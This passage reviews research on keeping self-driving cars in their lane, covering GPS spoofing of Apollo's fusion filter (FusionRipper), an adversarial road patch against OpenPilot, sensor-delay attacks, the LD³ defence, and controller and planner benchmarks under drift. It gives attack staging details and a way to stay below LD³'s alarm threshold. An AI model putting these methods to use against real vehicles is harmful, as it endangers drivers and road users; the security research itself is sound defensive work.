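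An attacker in a following car cannot observe the filter's uncertainty, so FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, infers it from the victim's driving. In the waiting stage, the attacker adds a small, constant sideways offset to the victim's GPS position. The car hardly moves if the filter's uncertainty is low, but if it drifts about 0.3 m from the centre of its lane, several times Apollo's normal localization error of 0.054 m, the filter is probably giving GPS a lot of weight. The growing stage then multiplies the offset by a constant factor every second. The outlier test compares each false position with an estimate that has already moved, so it accepts offsets that it would have rejected at the start. The car moves in the opposite direction to the offset, as it does with any position bias.

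For attacks lasting up to two minutes, Shen and colleagues report success rates on each of six recordings of at least 97% for driving the car off the road and at least 91.3% for driving it into the oncoming lane, though their detailed results give 91.1% as the lowest oncoming-lane rate. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. Both stages of the attack were necessary. On the Sunnyvale recording, the full attack drove the car off the road 98% of the time, compared with 14% for the waiting stage alone and 10% for the growing stage alone.

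Random offsets succeeded only 3.7% of the time on that recording, probably because the filter rejected the large ones. Unlike white noise, the offsets could not cancel out, because Shen and colleagues drew them between 0 and 10 m and always to the same side. On two less accurate filters, random offsets drove the car off the road more than 95% of the time, so an attacker needs to plan only if the filter is accurate.

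### What was real in the FusionRipper tests

Shen and colleagues simulated the attack by writing false positions into sensor recordings from real drives, without transmitting signals or attacking a real car. They assumed that the following car could track its victim to within a few centimetres. Five recordings lacked the map needed for lidar matching, so they used the true position instead, which made the attack harder. For the main results, they also assumed that every sideways error in the estimated position displaces the car by the same distance in the opposite direction. When they added Apollo's steering controller to the calculation for the Sunnyvale recording, the success rates barely changed, at 97.0% and 93.9%. In a driving simulator, the attacked cars hit a road barrier and a traffic sign.

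The headline rates overstate how often an actual attack would succeed. For each recording, they come from the best of 180 combinations of starting offset and growth factor, chosen after trying all of them on that recording. When Shen and colleagues chose the combination using other recordings, as a real attacker would have to, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The attempts also began only about a second apart, so two-minute attempts in a recording of a few minutes overlap heavily, and one weak period can account for dozens of successes. All six recordings contained such periods, which is worrying, but six drives are too few to show how common they are.

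These results describe Apollo as it was in 2020, and the software of companies such as Waymo was not available for testing. Later work on spoofing treats the problem as unsolved. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) notes that conventional detectors often miss a series of small steps in one direction. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), a sophisticated attacker can evade fusion filters entirely by keeping the false track consistent with the car's motion and the road network. Comparing the directions of incoming signals can reveal such an attack, but this requires several synchronized antennas, which many self-driving cars lack.

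### Checking the position against the lane lines

A camera that detects lane markings measures the car's place in its lane without GPS. It can therefore supply the independent second measurement needed to expose a position bias. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a defence called LD³ on this idea. The defence computes the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and a map ($D_M$) and once from the camera ($D_L$). It then accumulates the disagreement:

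$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + |D_M - D_L| - 0.6\right).$$

An alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds 0.1 m. In normal driving the two readings always differed by less than 0.6 m, so $S$ stayed at zero. A disagreement of 0.75 m triggers the alarm immediately, and one that stays at 0.65 m triggers it on the third reading.

LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on four recordings without a false alarm. The researchers chose its two thresholds on the same recordings, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On a separate 25 km night drive, with 98 attacked stretches and 98 normal ones, LD³ again detected every attack without a false alarm.

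On the recordings, though, the alarm comes earlier than it would in a moving car. Shen, Luo and colleagues let the fused position drift one way and shifted the camera's reading equally the other way, so an error of 0.35 m puts the two readings 0.7 m apart. In a closed loop, the controller keeps the fused position near the lane centre, and only the car drifts away from it. The readings then differ by the position error alone, which has to reach about 0.7 m before the alarm sounds. Closed-loop simulations avoid this problem. In them, the car's largest deviation averaged 0.43 to 0.69 m across four driving scenarios, and all four averages were less than the distance at which the car would touch the line.

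Once LD³ detects an attack, it has to stop the car. It brakes at 4 m/s² and steers by a mixture of the two positions, giving less weight to whichever has recently shown larger deviations from the lane centre. On the motorway recordings, stopping took about seven seconds. Four attacks pushed the car onto the line in that time, but it always came to rest inside its lane. A simpler version that braked but kept steering by the fused position did far worse. On one motorway recording, more than three quarters of the attacks still reached their goal of 1.9 m despite being detected.

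The team also drove a car-sized test chassis in a car park at up to 4 m/s. The chassis ended up 2.59 m off its line without the defence and strayed at most 0.36 m with it. This tested the stopping manoeuvre but not the camera, because the lane position came from a map and the uncorrupted localization data.

An attacker who knows the thresholds can avoid raising the alarm by keeping a steady position error just under 0.6 m. This error adds to any other bias that pushes the car the same way, and on a local road with 0.48 m to spare, it is enough by itself to take the car over the line. Shen, Luo and colleagues calculate that a stealthy attacker could reach 0.7 m, or up to 1.29 m by attacking during a rare, large error in lane detection. They consider the 1.29 m case unrealistic. It would still be a lane departure, though just short of the 1.3 m they set as the attack's goal on local roads.

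LD³ also needs lane markings. This is a small limitation because FusionRipper cannot choose where a weak period will occur, and only 15 of 1,813 attempts reached their goal on unmarked stretches. Simultaneous attacks on the camera and GPS remain untested. The researchers think these would be very hard to coordinate, since the attacker has to place a pattern on the road before knowing where the filter will weaken.

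### A road patch designed for a moving camera

Lane centring, a driver-assistance function, steers by the lane lines a camera detects. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied it in OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes the lane-detection network detect the lane as bending to one side. The patch includes an unchanged copy of any real lane lines it covers.

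One false image achieves almost nothing. The steering may turn by only 0.25° every 10 ms, or 1.25° before the next image arrives, and at 45 mph (20 m/s) this moves the car sideways by 0.3 mm at most. (The figures fit an angle at the steering wheel, which turns about 14 times as far as the road wheels.) Eighteen such images, each acting alone, would move the car about 5 mm. In sequence they are far more effective, because each adds to the steering angle that the previous ones left behind. If the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate $r$, measured at the road wheels, the deviation grows with the cube of time:

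$$e = \frac{v^2 r\,t^3}{6L}.$$

Sato and colleagues count a car as leaving its lane when it has moved 0.285 m sideways on a local road or 0.735 m on a highway. At 45 mph, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m moves 0.285 m sideways in about 0.7 s and 0.735 m in about 1.0 s.

The images in the sequence also depend on one another. Once the car steers left, the camera sees the patch from further left and at a different angle, and a pattern that worked from the original position may stop working. Testing each of the thousands of trial patterns with a real car would be impractical. Sato and colleagues therefore took one recorded drive, used the kinematic bicycle model to calculate where the car would go, and shifted and rotated each recorded image to match. They then adjusted the pattern to bend the detected lane across the whole sequence. The attacker does all the planning in advance, because the patch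 doesn't change once it is on the road.

The evaluation used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how inconspicuous the patch had to be. The car left its lane in at most 0.903 s on average, close to the fastest the steering limit permits. The clearest evidence that planning for the car's own movement matters is the comparison with a pattern optimized for a single image, viewed from many positions. That pattern succeeded in 50% of cases with a 36 m patch, compared with 100% for the full method, and in none with a 12 m patch, compared with 66%.

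Sato and colleagues assume that drivers take 2.5 s on average to react to a road hazard. By then the car has been out of its lane for about 1.6 s and has travelled another 32 m. Even a driver who responded within one second would usually be too late. However, the local-road threshold of 0.285 m is easy to reach, as it is well below the 0.48 m margin used earlier for a mid-size car.

The 80 scenarios used real images, but the patch, the shifted views and the car's movements were all synthetic. Other tests filled in parts of the chain:

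- In a simulator, OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions.
- On a printed road at 1:12 scale, a stationary OpenPilot camera produced a steering command of 24.5° to the left, against a planned 23.4°.
- A real Toyota Camry at 28 mph hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials. Sato and colleagues fed the false lane lines directly into the software and laid no patch on the road.

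The Camry's own safety functions did not prevent any of the ten collisions. Automatic braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 s before impact. OpenPilot's lane departure warning did not activate because it relied on the same corrupted lane detection.

Filtering the images did not help either. Sato and colleagues tried five standard methods, including blurring and compression, but at settings mild enough to leave normal driving intact, each let at least 99% of the attacks through. Jiao, Liang and colleagues had more success by changing the planner and controller in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021). They noticed that the network's confidence drops sharply as the car approaches a patch. When this happens, their version of OpenPilot uses whichever of the last seven images the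 network was most confident about, widens its estimate of where the lane lines could be, and brakes. In simulation, this cut the car's deviation by 55% to 91%, from 0.8–1.2 m to 0.1–0.4 m. They did not test patches designed to keep the network's confidence high, an obvious next step for an attacker.

### Lane detection in later versions

The 80 scenarios used a version of OpenPilot from December 2019, so the success rates are out of date, but the weakness seems to have persisted. *LanEvil* (2024) ran OpenPilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that road damage alone could move the car more than 0.285 m within 2.5 s in 92.31% of the frames. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested the Comma 3X, a newer device that runs OpenPilot, on a miniature road. The software mistook projected strips of light for lane markings, and brighter strips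 misled it sooner. The researchers moved the device along the road themselves, so the test confirms the perception error but not the resulting steering.

A perception error does not always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack that fooled an object detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. Tests need to include anything that might prevent a crash. The simulation platform in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) adds driver reactions, emergency braking and collision warnings to real control software.

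### Delaying a sensor instead of falsifying it

An attacker can also leave every reading genuine and deliver it late. A reading $y$ that arrives τ seconds late is wrong by about

$$y(t-\tau) - y(t) \approx -\tau\,\dot y .$$

A delay in a sensor reading produces a time-correlated perturbation without any added noise, because the error keeps its sign for as long as the measured quantity keeps changing in the same direction. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, a delay of half a second makes its measured position wrong by 0.25 m. If nothing is changing, the delay does no harm. A plausibility check on one sensor does not flag the delayed readings, because each was correct when the sensor took it.

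*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that delaying lidar data by a single frame cut car detection accuracy by up to 88.5%, and delaying camera images by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73%. In simulations with Autoware, the attack caused collisions and needless braking.

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, added planning by making the adversary a learned policy. At each step, it chooses whether to attack and, if so, whether to replace the camera image or the numerical data (speed and route points) with the reading from ten steps earlier. Its inputs are the current sensor data, the action that the driving policy would take, and the number of attacks left. It can attack up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. The driving policies stayed fixed in this study, although adversaries of this general kind can also help to train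 a policy.

The tests took place in CARLA, in dense traffic and clear weather. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and DARRL is designed to withstand worst-case sensor errors. The fourth policy uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Driving policy | No attack | Random delays, one input | Random delays, both inputs | Planned added noise | Planned delays (STA) |
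|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language model | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

The delays did damage mostly because of their timing. Random delays used nearly the whole budget and did little damage, while planned delays did far more with 24 to 27 attacks per episode. Planned delays also did clearly more damage than planned noise to PPO and the vision-language model. For SAC the difference was only three or four episodes in 250, which could easily be chance. DARRL was more vulnerable to added noise than to delays, so a test with one kind of perturbation is weak evidence of robustness to the other. The results are also weak evidence about DARRL's defence, because Xiong and Chang trained their own version and state that all the policies learned from clean observations.

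Xiong and Chang attribute the damage to mismatched sensors, but their results don't establish this. Delaying both inputs together keeps them consistent with each other, yet it caused more collisions than delaying one at random. Old data may be harmful whether or not the sensors agree. Xiong and Chang don't give the length of a step in seconds. At 20 steps a second, the delay would be half a second, close to the 0.6 s at which the lane-keeping loop of the previous section becomes unstable.

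For lane keeping, the main limitation is that the study counts only collisions. It would count a car as safe if it left its lane without hitting anything, and as a failure if it stayed in its lane but braked too late to avoid a collision. The adversary was also rewarded only for collisions, so it was not trained to find delays that push a car steadily out of its lane.

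## Correcting for drift inside the controller

The resting error calculated earlier, $b/k_1 - s - (k_2/k_1)h$, contains a steering bias $b$, a position bias $s$ and a heading bias $h$. Conventional control methods can remove the steering and heading biases, but they can remove the position bias only if the controller has a second measurement of the car's position.

### Integral action

The simplest remedy, integral action, adds a third term to the control law, which grows for as long as the measured error lasts:

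$$\delta = -k_1(e+s) - k_2(\psi+h) - k_i\int (e+s)\,dt .$$

Once the car has settled, the steering angle is constant, so the integral has stopped changing, which requires $e + s = 0$. If the position sensor is accurate, the car returns to the centre of its lane, and the integral's steering exactly cancels the bias.

If the steering bias keeps growing at a rate $r$, the integral term has to grow at the same rate, which requires a lasting error of $e = r/k_i$. With $r$ = 0.01° per second and $k_i$ = 0.001 rad/(m·s), the example car runs 0.17 m off centre while the drift continues. Without integral action, the same drift would take it out of its lane in about 25 s.

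A larger $k_i$ would shrink this error, but a control textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University lists oscillation and possible instability among the costs of integral action. By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test, the example loop is stable only if

$$k_i < \frac{v\,k_1 k_2}{L} \approx 0.009\ \text{rad/(m·s)} .$$

The chosen value is about a ninth of the limit and leaves the damping almost unchanged. At half the limit, the error under the same drift would be only 0.04 m, but the damping ratio would fall to about 0.2 and the car would weave. Delay and soft tyres lower the limit further.

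Integral action is also slow. In the example, it corrects an error with a time constant of about 4 s, while a car can leave its lane in 2 s. A sudden steering bias of 0.3° pushes the car 0.95 m off centre, compared with 1.1 m without integral action. The car still crosses the lane line and stays over it for about 1.5 s.

The benefit against a wandering error depends on the error's correlation time. The table shows the results of applying the earlier frequency calculation to an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck steering error with a standard deviation of 0.1°.

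| Correlation time | Spread of lateral error without integral action | With integral action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.21 m | 0.22 m |
| 1 s | 0.26 m | 0.27 m |
| 5 s | 0.33 m | 0.26 m |
| 60 s | 0.35 m | 0.10 m |

Integral action slightly worsens errors that last about a second, because they have often changed sign by the time the integral has built up. It would show no benefit in a test with half-second noise but would completely correct the error in a test with a constant bias.

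The integral term can also wind up. Calerga's *PID Windup* explains that when the steering saturates, commanding more has no effect, which breaks the feedback loop. The error persists, so the integral keeps growing. When the disturbance ends, the controller still applies the steering that the integral has built up, and the car overshoots.

The same thing happens if a driver overpowers the system. Suppose a driver holds the example car 0.5 m to the left for ten seconds to pass some roadworks, while the controller is still running. The integral stores 0.29° of rightward steering. When the driver lets go, the car swings about 1 m to the right of centre and leaves its lane.

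Anti-windup schemes reduce the accumulated integral term while the steering cannot follow the command. This prevents the overshoot, but the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* notes that the response remains slow because of a physical limit of the actuator.

### Estimating the steering bias

A disturbance observer does not wait for the car to drift. It compares how the car should be turning with how it is turning. A measured turning rate ω at a commanded angle δ implies a bias of

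$$\hat b = \frac{L\,\omega}{v} - \delta ,$$

which the controller smooths and subtracts from its next command. With a smoothing time of half a second, the sudden 0.3° bias moves the example car only 0.26 m.

Gyroscope error limits the accuracy of the estimate, but the effect is small at motorway speed. An uncorrected offset of 0.04° per second, the figure from Bosch's data sheet, would put the car about 1 cm off centre.

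The observer does not correct the heading bias, though, because it uses the turning rate, not the heading. Integral action corrects it because it keeps adjusting the steering until the measured position is right, whatever the heading sensor reads. The middle column below uses the earlier combination of a 0.1° steering bias, a 0.3 m position bias and a 0.5° heading bias.

| Controller | Resting error with all three biases | Peak error after a sudden 0.3° steering bias |
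|---|---|---|
| Proportional steering only | 0.94 m | 1.1 m |
| With integral action | 0.30 m | 0.95 m |
| With a disturbance observer | 0.59 m | 0.26 m |

A controller can use both, which would give it the smaller resting error and the smaller peak. The remaining 0.30 m is the position bias.

Observers can also be too fast. *Design of Robust Path-Following Control System for Self-driving Vehicles* (2020) uses two high-gain observers to estimate and cancel disturbances to the car's sideways motion and rotation. High-gain observers tend to overshoot when they start, and at one test site this overshoot drove the steering to its limit twice in the first 0.08 s.

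*NeuroDOB* (2025) replaces the formula with a neural network that adds a correction to a conventional steering controller. In simulation, the correction reduced the root-mean-square error by more than 80%. One of the test cases used the same road for training and evaluation, so the figure may not hold on other roads. A learned driving policy with a memory of past observations could infer a bias in a similar way.

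### Steering offsets in driver-assistance software

Production software usually estimates the steering offset over a much longer period. Autoware Foundation's estimator is a Kalman filter based on the same comparison of steering angle and turning rate. Its default settings suit misalignment that lasts for months. For the example car at 30 m/s, with ten updates a second, a settled filter takes about 42 s to correct 63% of a new offset.

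The filter also pauses when the car turns faster than 0.02 rad/s, which at this speed happens on any bend with a radius under 1,500 m. It passes a new estimate to the controller only if that estimate differs from the last one by more than 0.001 rad, or 0.06°. An error just below that threshold would leave the example car 0.2 m off centre unless something else corrected it.

OpenPilot handles slow and fast changes separately. An older version of its code, *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, estimates a fast offset and an average offset that it saves and reuses on the next drive. At each update, it feeds the filter an artificial measurement of zero for the fast offset, which pulls the estimate back towards zero, much like the mean reversion in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. The code also estimates the sideways slope of the road, which helps the filter distinguish a slope from a steering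 fault.

Driving on a straight road provides almost no information about tyre stiffness or the steering ratio. According to comments in the same code, the filter's uncertainty would keep growing on long straight stretches, and its estimates would start to change rapidly. To prevent this, the program feeds its current estimates back in as weak measurements. It also resets its stiffness estimate before every drive, because a wet road lowers the stiffness and the software cannot detect that.

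NVIDIA's calibration instead requires a speed above 10 m/s and gradual lane changes, which presumably help to separate a steering offset from understeer. It also depends on an accurately calibrated inertial sensor, so a fault there can affect the steering.

### Predictive control with an estimated offset

Model predictive control calculates how the car would move under different steering sequences over the next fraction of a second or more, applies the first step of the best one, then repeats the calculation. It can respect limits on steering and position, which a simple feedback law ignores. But if the model omits a constant disturbance, every prediction is wrong in the same direction and the car settles off centre.

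Offset-free predictive control adds the disturbance to the model as an unknown constant, $d_{k+1} = d_k$. Lee's 2026 lane-keeping controller works in three stages:

1. A Kalman filter estimates the car's motion and the disturbance together.
2. A target selector calculates the steering angle that would hold the car on the centre line despite that disturbance.
3. A regulator chooses the steering that brings the car to this target.

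Lee treated road curvature as the unknown disturbance and simulated a car at 20 m/s on two bends. Without the disturbance estimate, the car was up to about 0.5 m off centre. With it, the error stayed below 0.025 m and was largest around the ends of the bends.

These figures confirm the mathematics more than they predict a real car's performance. The tighter bend has a radius of 12.5 m, so at 20 m/s the car would need a sideways acceleration of more than 3 g. Ordinary road tyres can't provide that, but Lee's model allows it because the modelled tyre force rises in proportion to slip without limit.

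Lee also tested the controller in TORCS, a racing simulator, where a neural network estimated the car's position and heading from camera images. On one track with normal friction, the car left its lane once the added white noise reached 2% of the measured values, or 1 cm at an offset of 0.5 m. The filter settings may explain this, because they let the disturbance estimate change quickly enough to follow noise as well as curvature. The noise vanished whenever the measured offset was zero, and Lee added no constant error to the camera's readings.

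*Interaction Dynamics for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that the offset disappears with any estimator that is unbiased in the long run, not just a Kalman filter, provided the measurements can reveal the disturbance. The paper leaves open how the combined loop behaves while the actuator is saturated, so estimating the disturbance does not settle the problem behind wind-up.

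### Reserving room for errors

Tube-based control limits the effect of a disturbance without identifying it. The designer assumes a maximum disturbance, calculates how far it could push the car from the planned path, and keeps that much room free on both sides. This region is called the tube.

In the example, the worst sequence of steering errors of up to 0.1° moves the car 0.38 m. The margin is 0.85 m, so the planned path must stay within 0.47 m of the lane centre. If the errors can reach 0.22°, the tube fills the whole margin and the method can no longer guarantee anything.

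The guarantee holds for white noise, drift and planned attacks because the calculation makes no assumption about how the error changes over time. This generality also makes the controller more cautious. Bujarbaruah and colleagues warn that designing for the worst possible road curvature would make the controller extremely conservative. They feed in the known curvature and narrow the bounds on the steering offset as the car drives, which reduces the uncertainty the controller must guard against.

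Lee's 2025 tube-based controller adjusts the margin it reserves to the curvature the camera detects. In simulation on the same two bends, the car still ran about 0.22 m off centre, because a tube limits an offset without removing it. Two more standard tube controllers did worse than ordinary predictive control. In TORCS, Lee's controller kept the error below 0.5 m at 72 and 80 km/h. A slower variant, which averaged 15 ms per calculation, left its lane at 80 km/h in the worst case.

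Lee tested neither a steering bias nor a sensor bias. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because Lee left a margin in the limits on steering angle, sideways speed and turning rate, but not in the limit on position, which stayed at 2 m from the centre. The simulator's lanes are 4 m wide, so a car at that limit would already be half over the line.

### Why a position bias stays hidden

Integral action, observers and offset-free control all work by detecting a mismatch between measurements and motion. A steering bias makes the car turn when the command is straight ahead. A heading bias shows up when the heading sensor reads 0.5° to the right but the car does not move sideways in its lane.

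A position bias produces no such contradiction. Once the car has settled off centre, it drives parallel to the lane, and every reading matches what an accurate sensor would give if the car were centred.

The formal version of this argument concerns integrating modes, quantities that keep their value until something changes them. Lateral position is one, because a car driving parallel to its lane stays the same distance from the lane's center. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) adds a constant measurement error to its model and has to exclude systems with integrating modes, because a constant error in measuring such a quantity would look the same as a real offset in it.

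More data does not help. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) proves a similar result for data assimilation, which combines a forecasting model with observations. If a shift in the true state leaves the observations unchanged, some biases fit the record equally well, however long it is. The proof covers linear models, and driving on a real road is not quite linear. On a bend of 600 m radius, a car 0.3 m off centre has to turn at a slightly different rate, but the difference is only about 0.0014° per second, and a gyroscope offset of 0.04° per second would hide it.

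An estimator can handle several unknowns if the measurements can distinguish between them. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) notes that the estimator's prediction error vanishes at steady state when there are as many disturbances as measurements. The bus controller that Lee reviews meets this condition, with three unknowns and three measurements (turning rate, heading error and lateral error), but it has to assume that the lateral position it receives is accurate.

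Detecting a position bias requires a second measurement whose errors have a different cause. The defence against false satellite positions, for example, uses lane lines detected by the camera. The difference between the two readings equals the difference between their biases, so it can reveal that at least one sensor is biased but not which one. If both biases are equal, the readings agree and the error goes undetected.

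With a third independent sensor, the controller can use the middle of the three readings. If one sensor is 0.3 m off and the others are accurate, the middle reading is correct, while an average would leave the car 0.1 m off centre.

Ordinary sensor fusion cannot replace such a check if it treats every error as white noise. After 100 readings with an assumed error of 0.3 m each, a filter would calculate an uncertainty of 0.03 m. If the error is actually a constant 0.3 m, the estimate is still off by 0.3 m, but the low uncertainty makes it look reliable.

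### Five controllers under drift

Ali and colleagues compared several of these methods in *CAPE*, their simulated 1:43-scale racing benchmark. A PID controller combines proportional, integral and derivative terms, and RISE adds an integral of the error's sign. Of the three predictive controllers, the nominal one uses a fixed control scheme, the adaptive one updates model parameters as it drives, and the robust one estimates a disturbance and keeps extra distance from the track edge.

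Each controller drove with three learned vehicle models at 11 noise levels, on a track absent from the models' training data. At every level above zero, the simulation added a random-walk bias to the heading and turning-rate measurements, a 20 ms steering delay, crosswind, and errors in mass and tyre grip. The table shows completed laps out of 11. DPM and DDM are earlier vehicle models, and EPM is the team's own.

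| Controller | DPM | DDM | EPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| RISE | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Nominal predictive | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Adaptive predictive | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Robust predictive | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The vehicle model mattered at least as much as the controller, partly because each learned model also served as the simulated car. The predictive controllers therefore planned with nearly the same model that moved the car, an advantage they would not have on a real track.

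The disturbance estimate brought no visible benefit. The robust controller never completed more laps than the nominal one, and with EPM at the 1% noise level, its average lateral error was 0.031 m, compared with 0.010 m for the nominal controller. The robust controller's extra safety distance may be responsible, since it reserves at least 0.10 m on each side of a track 0.46 m wide.

*CAPE* cannot show how well any of these controllers copes with drift. Ali and colleagues switched the gyroscope bias on together with all the other disturbances and never varied it separately, so a failed lap could have any of several causes. Some results also look like chance, because PID with DDM failed at the 0.5% noise level but finished at 1% and 2%. The benchmark includes no lasting steering offset or position bias. Most completed laps took six to eight seconds, which gives a slow drift little time to build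 up.

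## Imitation, reinforcement learning and rules under drifting commands

*CAPE* could not isolate the effect of drift, but the drift track of Canevaro and colleagues' *Shift & Drift* benchmark came closer. It tested five driving planners without noise, with white noise on the commands, and with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise on the same commands. The planners learned to drive in different ways, so the results also give some evidence about which kind of training helps a planner recover.

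### The planners and the simulator

The tests ran in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its usual test set has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. In non-reactive traffic, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. In reactive traffic, a simple car-following rule controls the other vehicles. The planners receive a map and the positions of nearby objects, so the tests don't include camera or lidar errors.

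- **PDM-Closed** follows hand-written rules. It combines three paths (the lane's centre line and parallels 1 m to either side) with five target speeds, simulates all 15 combinations over four seconds, and picks the best.
- **PlanTF**, from Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), is a neural network that learned by imitating human drivers.
- **Diffusion Planner** also learned by imitation. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path.
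- **PLUTO** proposes several paths learned by imitation, and a rule-based layer helps to choose among them.
- **CaRL** learned by reinforcement learning, and is the only one of the five that did.

The first four planners output a path, which a fixed tracking controller converts into an acceleration and a steering rate. A kinematic bicycle model then computes the car's motion from these commands. CaRL outputs its commands directly, without a tracking controller.

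Canevaro and colleagues added noise of strength σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the steering rate, and of strength σ = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 to the acceleration. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

### What the score measures

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula for nuPlan's score. Each scenario receives

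$$\text{score} = \prod_m s_m \times \frac{\sum_w g_w s_w}{\sum_w g_w},$$

where every $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and the $g_w$ are weights. The product on the left covers serious failures. Hitting another road user through the car's own fault, leaving the drivable area, or covering less than 20% of the human driver's distance reduces the score to zero. Driving more than 2 m along an oncoming lane halves it, and more than 6 m reduces it to zero. The weighted average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). The final score is the average over all scenarios, scaled to 100.

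For example, a car that makes 90% of the human driver's progress and fails only the comfort test scores 84. If it also drives 3 m along an oncoming lane, it scores 42.

The score does not measure lane departure, so a car can wander into the next lane in its own direction without losing points as long as it hits nobody and keeps a safe time to collision. Drift therefore lowers the score only once it has become dangerous. The score also penalizes a rough ride, which noise can cause even if the car stays in its lane. But comfort accounts for only 2/16 of the score, so discomfort alone can lower it by at most 12.5 points.

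### Results

The table gives the scores in non-reactive traffic, with the standard deviation across the three seeds for the strongest noise.

| Planner | No noise | White, weak | White, medium | White, strong | Drifting, weak | Drifting, medium | Drifting, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 88.4 ± 3.0 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 87.1 ± 4.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 76.5 ± 3.3 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 70.5 ± 3.5 |
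| PLUTO | 92.9 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 67.9 ± 2.2 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 63.4 ± 2.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 63.4 ± 7.5 | 84.3 | 68.0 | 52.9 ± 7.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0 | 68.8 | 52.0 ± 2.9 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 42.7 ± 1.0 |

Without noise, the top three planners are about one point apart. Strong drifting noise lowers CaRL's score by 7%, PDM-Closed's by 24%, PLUTO's by 32%, Diffusion Planner's by 41% and PlanTF's by 49%. The order is the same in reactive traffic, where scores under this noise range from 85.8 for CaRL to 38.7 for PlanTF.

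In one plotted example with strong drifting noise, Diffusion Planner moves away from the centre of its lane over several seconds and then crosses into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stays near the centre. Canevaro and colleagues don't say how often this happened. For the noisy runs they give only the combined score, which doesn't distinguish a slow drift across the line from a rear-end collision caused by noise on the acceleration.

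They repeated the tests on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco, where all five planners score much lower even without noise. They conclude that noise compounds the difficulty of unfamiliar places and that CaRL's advantage becomes even larger, but the scores don't really support this. Strong drifting noise lowers Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on the usual scenarios but only 7 on the new ones. It widens CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed from 1 to 17 points on the usual scenarios, and from 25 to 28 on the new ones.

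Part of the reason may be that the new scenarios have looser limits. A car can leave the drivable area by 3 m instead of 0.3 m, and drive 4 m along an oncoming lane instead of 2 m, before it loses points. Slow driving may also contribute, since PlanTF covers only about a third of the human driver's distance in these scenarios and has less opportunity to drift.

### Compounding error

An imitation planner learns from recordings that contain few examples of getting back on course, so if a mistake takes the car off course, the planner's next decision is likely to be worse. This is called compounding error.

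Suppose that at each of $T$ steps the planner has a small probability ε of making such a mistake, and that it never recovers. A mistake at step $t$ spoils the remaining $T-t$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,T^2}{2}.$$

A nuPlan scenario has 150 steps. A planner that made one mistake per thousand steps and never recovered would spend about 11 of the 150 steps off course on average. If it always recovered within a second (ten steps), the average would be about 1.5. Time off course would then grow in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square.

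*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites the formal version of this argument. The loss of performance is at most $2T^2\varepsilon$ for imitation learning and at most $T\varepsilon$ for DAgger, a method in which an expert shows the learner what to do in the situations the learner gets into. These are worst-case limits, so a particular planner may do much better. DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in new situations, so recorded drives are not enough.

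In the drift track, noise pushes the car off course at every step, however good the planner's decisions are, so the track mainly tests how well the planner recovers.

The imitation planners had some training in recovering from disturbances. In half of Diffusion Planner's training samples, the car starts from an artificially disturbed position and must return. But these disturbances follow a fixed pattern, whereas in the drift track the push continues while the planner corrects. Earlier imitation planners had the same difficulty. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports that neither such data augmentation nor closed-loop training overcame it.

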